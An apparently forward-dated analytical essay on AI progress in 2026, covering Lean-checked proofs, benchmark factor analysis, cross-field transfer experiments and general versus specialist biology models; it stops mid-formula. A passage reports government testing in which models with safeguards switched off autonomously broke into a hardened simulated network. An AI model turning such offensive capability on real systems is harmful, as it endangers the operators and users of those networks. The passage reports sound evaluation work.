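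Lean was indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. The whole process took a day. Others have since cut the code to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in one heavily compressed version, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* Without a proof assistant, mathematicians would probably still be waiting for a proof they could read.

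Lean also makes it easier to trust work from people without a reputation. In *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, therandomarchivist reports that by late November a sixteen-year-old working with GPT-6.2 Astra had a public catalogue of 168 results, and that Lean had verified the stated results in 87 of them. Few experts would have found time to check that many papers from a school student themselves.

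Even in mathematics, though, most of the October results lacked a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues put the share with one at 42%, while Hindustan Times counted 127, or about a third. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 other proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as one would expect if formal checking works. *Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post on the release, questions whether readers should trust even the Lean versions. That doubt is reasonable where nobody has compared the formal statement with the original problem, but it is much weaker for the Riemann proof, because the Lean community made that comparison.

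### What changed in the models

Proof assistants may have mattered more in training models than in checking finished work. Once a model has mastered contest mathematics, developers run out of useful exercises for reinforcement learning. Open problems provide harder ones, and developers can use a proof checker to reward correct answers that nobody knew in advance. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* mentions speculation that the October papers were a by-product of such a training run. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and a company can also train a model without a proof assistant, on problems with known numerical answers. It is therefore uncertain how much Lean contributed to the models' ability.

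The breadth of the October release is good evidence that the models had gained a general mathematical ability. One model produced results in algebra, geometry, probability and logic, although these subjects have separate literatures and Mathlib covers some much better than others. If progress in each subject had depended on its own library, the subjects should have changed at different times. Separately, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on.

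### What the three positions predicted

As with proteins and weather, mathematics had the resources it needed well before a method could exploit them. It had an enormous written record, precise questions and an exact checker. From these, a supporter of the maturity view could have predicted that mathematics would be among the first fields to change deeply, and Wei's verifier's law, published in 2025, implied the same. But this reasoning would also have applied several years earlier, when mathematicians hardly used AI.

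On the single-technology view, mathematics should have changed when general models became good enough, without a model built for mathematics, and that is roughly what happened. The view also implies that other fields should follow soon after each general advance, but in 2026 the largest changes were in deductive subjects. According to Defector's essay, physics is harder to transform because experiments have to decide between rival theories. An OpenAI researcher mentioned in the essay used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure is weak evidence, particularly as human physicists have not produced one either.

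The intermediate view is right about the combination but wrong about who had to make the investments. Mathematicians had built Mathlib, but most had made none of the other complementary investments expected of users under this view, and many of the major results came from companies using their own unreleased models. The field's knowledge changed before most mathematicians had changed how they worked. Outsiders could do the whole job because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or customers. Some of these outsiders were themselves mathematicians, though, and Alpöge's choice of direction seems to have mattered.

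None of the positions gave forecasters a reliable date. Interviewed for Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Tao correctly expected AI to sweep through large numbers of conjectures within a few years, but he later suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also a Millennium Prize Problem, a group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

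Improvements in general models best explain why mathematics changed in 2026 and not in 2020. The field's proof checkers and written record better explain why it changed before other fields, but they cannot fully explain the October results. The model solved only about 6% of the 4,000 problems, although all of them shared the same kind of written record and the same proof assistant.

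## Do AI abilities rise together across fields?

The models that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 were general-purpose models that also write essays and answer medical questions. If a single transferable ability explains their success, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at medicine and law, even if its developers add no training in either. Scores on standard tests (benchmarks) mostly rise together, but they could do so for other reasons. Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others provide better evidence.

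### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models with a method called principal component analysis. Suppose they have tested two old models and two new ones in mathematics and law, with these invented results:

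| Model | Mathematics | Law | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| Old B | 30 | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| New C | 70 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| New D | 80 | 70 | 75 | +5 |

The method looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Here the best choice gives both tests equal weight, so it amounts to the average. Every score equals 50, plus or minus 25 for the model's generation, plus or minus 5 for its leaning towards one subject. Statisticians measure variation in squares, so the average accounts for

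25² / (25² + 5²) = 625/650

or about 96% of the total. This weighted sum is called the first principal component. The difference between the two scores is the second component, and it accounts for the remaining 4%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 language models from 21 families, some trained specifically on code. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and use of several languages. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more components, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

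Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into ability, but much less in which abilities they gained. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of much weaker models. This is the pattern the single-technology view predicts.

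Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from November 2025, covers newer and harder tests, including some that require a model to operate a computer or interpret video. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation, though every benchmark still counted positively towards it. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at long practical tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

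Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in mathematics, its models had not become exceptional at it. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that abilities are separate. But in May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were almost as good at mathematics as their general scores implied, and by November Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either a general improvement or more training in mathematics could have closed the gap.

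Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare progress between fields, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

The common factor may have weakened since 2024. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released in the year to March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. In tests of people, a common factor usually explains 40–60%.

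Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would give the first component a share of at least a third. The newest models also scored close to full marks on several of the tests, and the small remaining differences may be mostly noise. A decline is possible but not established.

### Why scores could rise together without transfer

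The main problem is that a large common factor can arise just from new models beating old ones at everything. In the invented table, the common factor accounts for 96% of the variation, yet within each generation the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order). The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). But some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart, such as METR's, which runs from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

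Newer models also tend to be larger. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of scores was apparently a stand-in for model size, since it disappeared once the analysis treated size separately. This is compatible with the single-technology view, because a method that improves everything when developers make the network bigger would count as a shared technology. However, developers usually train bigger models on more text about every field, so the effect of size doesn't show whether larger models score higher because of a general ability or because of more specific knowledge.

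Developers may also be improving many abilities separately. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, where each ability requires separate work. Scores would rise together in the contingent world too, because customers want models that can do everything and developers have the money to train them on everything. Developers spend heavily on training exercises for particular industries, which suggests a contingent world, since much of that spending would be unnecessary if abilities transferred freely. But a developer might buy these exercises even if they also improved performance in other industries.

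An unfamiliar task would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what a company's training included. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 became substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. This is a promising example of transfer in a model best known for text and code, although related material in its training could have helped.

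The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three underlying factors and another found only one. Most benchmarks consist of questions, often in text, that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of what people do.

A common factor calculated from text benchmarks can miss a weakness in handling images. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that earlier moves have ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also had a text description containing no new information. The format made no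 significant difference to the scores of the 11 people who took the test. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Experiments can avoid most of these problems by changing only the training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of an open 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked answers. A larger model wrote these answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The researchers then tested all the copies in other subjects. Of the two imitation copies, the table shows the one that was better at mathematics.

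| Test scores (%) | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

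Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the results in every row. The gain was 26 points in mathematics, 15 in science and 11 in programming, but less than 3 in medicine. Medical questions probably depend more on facts, which practice in mathematics cannot supply. Part of the jump in planning may come from learning the answer format, because a model not trained to answer questions often fails just by giving its answer in the wrong form.

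Imitation transferred much less well. The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and medicine, and its average on the everyday tasks fell by more than half. Huan and colleagues compared how likely each model was to choose particular words before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed these probabilities less, and mainly for words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed them for many words unrelated to the task. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model can already produce, while imitation trains it to respond more like another model and overwrites some of its existing patterns.

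The researchers found the same contrast in more than 20 published models. Later work suggests that they were partly measuring how well the models had been fine-tuned. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other fields often falls at first and then recovers as fine-tuning continues, so an experiment that stops early can underestimate transfer. Training on detailed, verified solutions consistently improved performance in other fields, while training on poor solutions reduced it. However, as the models became better at reasoning, they also became less safe.

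*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a November 2026 replication, again found less transfer from fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. However, the gap depended heavily on the source of the worked answers used for fine-tuning. Answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning worked much better than answers from an ordinary model. With enough examples to cover rarer ways of solving problems, fine-tuning could match reinforcement learning. The variety of the training data may therefore matter as much as the training method.

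Some fields also seem to benefit more from transfer than others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in models' initial training text, improved readily after reinforcement learning on other subjects. This fits poorly with a strong single-technology view, because if training on other subjects mainly brings out what a model has already absorbed about a field, a field with few written records will gain less from it.

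Skills can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained small models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics made the models better at choosing between programs, but training on programs barely helped with mathematics. One suggested reason is that software tests are less reliable than mathematical checks, so the models learn less from them.

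Gains transfer unevenly between questions with a definite answer and open-ended requests, such as advice or an essay. Nobody can write a simple checker for an essay, so developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Training with a checker produced limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever subject the training questions covered.

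These experiments used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. They show that training on one field can improve a model's performance in another, but not how much this effect contributed to progress in the largest commercial models. Companies train those models on many fields at once and do not publish experiments that leave one field out.

### Similar trends at different levels

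Abilities that rise together can still reach a useful level years apart. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses existing benchmarks to extend the measure from software to other kinds of task. The trends were similarly exponential, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly a hundred times shorter than those for software, science questions and mathematics contests.

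A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, as software horizons did before 2024, the lagging field reaches any given level almost four years after the leading one. At the more recent pace of four months, the delay is just over two years. Comparing growth rates would suggest that the abilities rise together, even though someone waiting for a model that could process invoices would face a long delay. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

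These comparisons are rough, and even the software figures are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. That kind of error can't explain a hundredfold difference, though some of the difference may come from clumsy software for letting models see and control a screen.

British government tests found broad progress over a shorter period. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40% over about the same period. Models also overtook researchers with PhDs on biology and chemistry knowledge tests.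 But knowledge tests are much easier for a language model than laboratory work, so these results are weaker evidence that biology and chemistry will change as fast as software.

### Hackers and codebreakers

The most abrupt gains outside mathematics in 2026 came in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

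The models were told only to obtain the password data of an administrator in the research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let them reach protected systems more easily than intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so they don't explain the difference in results.

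That same autumn, people using general models solved dozens of historical ciphers, the news agency AFP reports in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Using GPT-6 Astra, the engineer Carter Church deciphered an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

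Ciphers may be better evidence of transfer than hacking or programming. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models in hacking and programming, so those skills could have improved separately, but they have little reason to train a model on the secret correspondence of Napoleon's officers. Some of the skills needed to decipher it, such as testing many hypotheses and recognising a likely word in old French, could have come from work on other problems. However, nobody has published a controlled experiment, and part of the rush of decipherments could be due to renewed interest from people with a powerful new tool.

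A shared ability can produce sudden, simultaneous successes even if it grows smoothly. Epoch AI's general index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*·(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply the score responds. With *α* equal to 1, a model three units below the difficulty scores about 5%, and one three units above it scores about 95%. Several tests of similar difficulty would therefore fall within a short time of each other, and harder ones would have to wait.

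The same models improved much more on some tests than on others, though percentages on different tests are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On a test of operating a computer, it reports 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a rise of about seven points between the two models, while the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%.

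### Work without a clear right answer

Mathematics, hacking and ciphers are all difficult, but success in them can be confirmed. A proof checker accepts the proof, the password data opens the system, or the decoded letter makes sense. Much professional work can't be checked this way, and the general score is a poorer guide to how well AI does it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

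The test covers one small organisation, and its staff are judging how well a machine does their jobs. But a 17-point gap between models with almost the same general score is evidence against the idea that a single number captures most of what matters. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

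Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The transfer experiments suggest one reason for such a gap, because training with automatic checkers improved open-ended work only up to a point. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

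It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because there is no common scale for a proof and a policy report. AI has clearly improved at open-ended work. In an earlier test, an Epoch AI researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article. The result looked fine on the surface but had so many problems that the researcher would rather have started again. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 was averaging 82% of the staff standard, though on a different set of tasks. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes giving the same model challenges that included turning a small keyboard into a game console and planning a business, and judges it "almost" AGI, with gaps that are becoming harder to describe.

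The evidence suggests that AI abilities rise together substantially on tasks that a model can do in text or code and that someone can check. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, each point gained in mathematics came with roughly half a point in science and programming, without training in either. A shared rise is much less certain for medical knowledge, images, operating a computer and open-ended work. Those abilities have improved in the same years, but developers have also trained models on them directly, so progress in mathematics may not lead to progress in fields that depend on them.

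## Have general models replaced models built for one field?

General models settled the mathematical problems of 2026, but the advances in protein structure and weather forecasting came from models trained on one field's data. If general models keep improving, specialists might stop building models for their own fields. Biology is the best test because biologists use both kinds of model.

Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The share of biologists who use language models is probably much higher. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of late-2025 biomedical papers, and Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, reports that few researchers disclose such help.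 But the 17% may overstate the role of language models in the research itself, because an author might acknowledge ChatGPT, unlike AlphaFold, just for correcting the grammar.

Evidence from a single point in time can't show whether general models are replacing specialised ones. What transfers between fields is more informative, whether it is a training method, a trained model's parameters, or an agent that operates a field's own software.

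### Methods and trained models

Protein researchers borrowed much of their method from work on text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing words that had been hidden from it. The developers of ESM-1b used the same kind of transformer and the same exercise on 250 million protein sequences, according to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*. The training program hides a random set of amino acids and minimises

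loss = −Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | visible amino acids)

*p* is the probability the network gives the true amino acid *x*ᵢ at position *i*, and the sum runs over the hidden positions. Proteins are made from 20 standard amino acids, so a network that gives each the same probability gives the true one 0.05, which adds about 3.0 to the loss. Raising that probability to 0.5 reduces the addition to about 0.7. To improve, the network has to learn which amino acids can persist through evolution at each position, which depends on the protein's shape and function.

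*PLM-interact* describes a model that adapted another training task from language models. Models like BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. The biologists replaced the two sentences with two proteins and trained their model to judge whether the proteins interact. They had to adjust the training method, and got the best results when they weighted predicting hidden amino acids ten times as heavily as judging interaction.

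ESM-1b was trained on protein sequences, not text. Its method came from language research, but a field without a large collection of sequences could not have used it. A borrowed method is therefore fairly weak support for the single-technology view.

Reusing a model's trained parameters carries over what it learned as well as its method. PLM-interact, for example, is a fine-tuned version of ESM-2, a later protein model in the same family. Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. It searched roughly 34,000 papers, used language models to pick out those that described training a relevant model, and checked the 72 most notable models by hand. About one in five models in the database (253) were fine-tuned from an existing model. ESM-2 was the starting point for 58 of them, followed by ProtBERT with 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 with 7 each.

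All four are protein models. They account for only about a third of the 253, so some of the rest may have started from a general language model. Still, the most common transfer was from one biological task to another. This is evidence for a technology shared within biology, but not for one that serves every field.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Even within biology, the broadest or largest model is often not the best. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, highlights two small models that beat much larger ones.

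The smaller of the two, MSA Pairformer, has 111 million parameters. Many protein language models receive a single sequence and must rely on information about its relatives stored in their parameters. MSA Pairformer also receives the related sequences, aligned so it can compare matching positions. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* describes this as shifting the burden of knowledge from the parameters to the sequences supplied. *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer* reports that the model was 6 percentage points better than a 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 at predicting which amino acids touch.

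The AI Index also says that MSA Pairformer beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, but the scores in its own chart do not support this. ProteinGym tests how accurately a model ranks mutated versions of a protein by how well they work in the laboratory, and a score of 1 would mean that the model's ranking matched the laboratory results perfectly.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Receives related sequences? | ProteinGym score |
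|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA Transformer | 2021 | 100 million | Yes | 0.45 |
| ESM-2 | 2022 | 3 billion | No | 0.41 |
| PoET | 2023 | 200 million | Yes | 0.47 |
| MSA Pairformer | 2025 | 111 million | Yes | 0.45 |
| E1, small | 2025 | 150 million | No | 0.40 |
| E1, small | 2025 | 150 million | Yes | 0.47 |
| E1, large | 2025 | 600 million | No | 0.42 |
| E1, large | 2025 | 600 million | Yes | 0.48 |

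MSA Pairformer only equals a similar model from 2021 and trails PoET, but the chart does support the broader point about size. The clearest comparison comes from the E1 models, made by the company Profluent. Making the model four times larger raised the score from 0.40 to 0.42, while giving the small version related sequences raised it to 0.47.

The other small model, GPN-Star, predicts which changes in DNA are harmful. It is based on the idea that a position that has hardly changed over millions of years is probably important (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*). The model receives the matching stretch of DNA from many species and a family tree showing how closely the species are related. It learns by predicting hidden DNA letters.

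In a comparison charted by the AI Index, GPN-Star outscored its main rival there, Evo 2, by 0.75 to 0.53, where 1 would mean ranking every harmful variant above every harmless one. GPN-Star has 200 million parameters, while Evo 2 has 40 billion and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Training Evo 2 took thousands of times as much chip time, with more than 2,000 chips running for several months, compared with eight older chips running for several days for GPN-Star.

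The scores come from GPN-Star's developers, who chose tasks that suit their model. They acknowledge that the extra computation gives models like Evo 2 more flexibility and broader uses. Evo 2 can generate long stretches of DNA, for example. But GPN-Star has been of some practical use. Ye and colleagues added its predictions to an existing method for finding genes linked to human traits. Using data from about 162,000 people, the method then found 402 genes on average instead of 383. The number of findings that matched those of larger studies rose from 338 to 353.

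Models narrower than GPN-Star did not always beat it. Models built only for proteins were slightly better at predicting the measured effects of mutations in proteins, but GPN-Star beat three models built only for promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin to read a gene. The best model for promoters was therefore broader than the promoter-only models, though still narrower than Evo 2.

The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI in biology from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a similar result from a separate benchmark. General-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and identifying the mutations that change it, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

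All of these comparisons are between biological models, so they do not show how a general language model such as Claude would perform. Evo 2 is general only in that it covers all of life. The results are good evidence that a bigger, broader biological model is not always better. GPN-Star and similar models also depend heavily on mature data, because researchers must first sequence and align the genomes of many related species.

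Broad training has worked better in physics. Stanford HAI reports that GPhyT, a transformer trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, performed up to 29 times better than specialised models and could handle physical problems outside its training data without fine-tuning. Another model, PhysiX, applied what it had learned from ordinary videos to physical simulation. In hydrology, networks trained jointly on hundreds of river basins have consistently outperformed models that simulate the flow of water.

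Shared models may suit physical systems because the same equations govern many of them, and researchers can simulate as many examples as their computing budgets allow. However, the figure of 29 is a best case, and GPhyT is a broader physics model that replaced several narrow ones. It learned from simulations, not from text.

### General agents that run specialist software

An agent such as Claude can work in many fields without new training, so it is better evidence that those fields share a single technology than a borrowed method or a fine-tuned protein model is. But it may still depend on models that specialists built, as Claude did in Anthropic's protein-design experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens and a collection of papers, but no further scientific guidance, so Claude had to choose where on each target protein to aim and how to combine the specialist models.

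| | Designs that bound | Computing time for the specialist models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 22.6% | up to 12,500 chip-hours in total |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 26.7% | up to 12,500 chip-hours in total |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | up to 2,500 chip-hours per target |

Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%. When Claude worked on a single target, the protein RBX1, 40% of its designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier contest.

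It is hard to tell how much Claude itself contributed to these results. The success rate was higher when Claude worked on one target at a time, but this may be because each target then received more than twice as much computing. Anthropic did not report testing an expert or a simple script with the same specialist models and computing time. Most of the targets were common test cases with published results. None of the 90 designs for one difficult target, maltose-binding protein, was confirmed to bind. Only Opus 4.8, the less capable model overall, succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation.

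Another contest suggests that how people combine specialist tools matters a great deal. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, had asked entrants to design proteins that bind to part of the Nipah virus. Stanford HAI reports that 99 of the 1,026 designs bound. Only 2 of the 107 designs made with BoltzGen, a general tool for designing binders, were successful, compared with 8 of the 9 made with Mosaic, a method that combines several tools with expert tuning. Nine designs are too few for a reliable success rate, but the gap is large. If general agents can provide some of that expert tuning, more biologists will be able to use specialist models well.

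The evidence from beginners is consistent with this. NTI describes a randomised trial in which language models from around mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory work. A different study found that language models helped novices substantially with biology done on a computer. NTI also reports that general coding agents had made the software behind biological tools easier to use than dedicated scientific agents had in mid-2025. General models may therefore replace some of the specialised assistants built around biological tools before they replace the tools.

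Agents can also search for things that no specialist model was built to find. About 950 Claude agents searched a public DNA database and found a previously unknown enzyme system. This shows that agents can notice something new in a mature database, but it is not yet clear whether the discovery will matter to biologists, because working out what the enzymes do will take experiments.

The broadest example is the physicist Matthew Schwartz's toolkit for research with AI, which led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. This is what one would expect from a single transferable technology, since nobody could have built 18 field-specific models in that time. However, that averages only two manuscripts per field, and manuscripts measure output rather than impact. Experts also had to find the interesting questions, since the toolkit reduced the work needed to answer a question much more than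 the knowledge needed to choose one.

### Substitutes or complements?

Economists call two products substitutes if making one cheaper reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. General models would be substitutes for AlphaFold if they could predict a protein's shape themselves, but they are complements if they make AlphaFold easier to run.

In biology, general models so far seem mostly to complement specialist ones. Claude's protein designs depended on public specialist models, and each campaign against the full set of targets could run those models for up to 12,500 chip-hours, or about 17 months on one chip. Few biologists could have organised that much work by hand in 48 hours.

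Researchers are also still building specialist models. Stanford HAI counted 3,855 publications on AI-driven protein research in 2025, up 71% from 2024. In June 2026 the research organisation Biohub released a new generation of ESM models, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). One of the models designed proteins that bound five disease targets in laboratory tests. The growth in publications suggests that general models have not made specialist ones unnecessary, but it doesn't prove it, because AI research is growing in nearly every field. Epoch AI's database is also inconclusive, because it covers only papers that introduce a model and so misses biologists who chose a chatbot instead.

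Most of the models in the database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and even the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computation of the leading general models. Epoch AI judges that data limit progress in biology more than computation does. If so, an AI company could not overtake the specialists just by training a larger model on text, because it would also need their data.

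General models have also clearly replaced specialised software in some cases. In Anthropic's chemistry experiment, Claude Opus 5 worked without the manufacturer's software both to measure purity and to analyse a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged. The spectrum took it 23 minutes, and its hydrogen counts closely matched the laboratory's. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each such spectrum, so the main benefit may be that a chemist without the software or the training could get an answer.

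Much of the other work that general models take over is writing. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group. Of these leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis and 1% in the laboratory. Specialist protein models cannot draft regulatory reports, so in most of these uses general models are not replacing field-specific ones.

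Most of the evidence on both sides comes from the models' developers. Anthropic sells Claude, and the developers of GPN-Star and MSA Pairformer wanted to show that small models could outperform larger ones. Independent comparisons of a general agent alone, a specialist model alone and the two together would be more useful, particularly if each had the same computing time.

AI companies are investing in specialisation. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that NTI describes as the company's first leading model built for a particular domain. It beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a biology benchmark, with the largest gains in designing materials for copying and inserting genes. This advantage is modest, and newer general models may have erased it. OpenAI also released software that connects its coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools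 and data sources, many of which biologists had built for their own field.

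## Can AI produce the data and tools that a field lacks?

General agents still rely heavily on databases, models and laboratory methods that specialists built. If AI could build the data and tools a field lacks, the field would no longer have to wait for its own researchers, and its maturity would depend on how good the general technology was. The maturity view would still be right that a field needs these resources, but they would come from general AI, as the single-technology view holds. Mathematics is already close to this point. In laboratory science and robotics, AI has sped up some steps and left others about as slow as before.

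### How much sooner would lagging fields arrive?

In the arrival-time model, a field that has *D*₀ examples and needs *D** waits *t*₀ = ln(*D**/*D*₀)/*g* years, where *g* is the growth rate of its data. If AI doubles *g*, every wait halves, and so does the gap between any two fields. If AI keeps improving, so that *g* itself grows at a continuous rate *h*, the wait becomes

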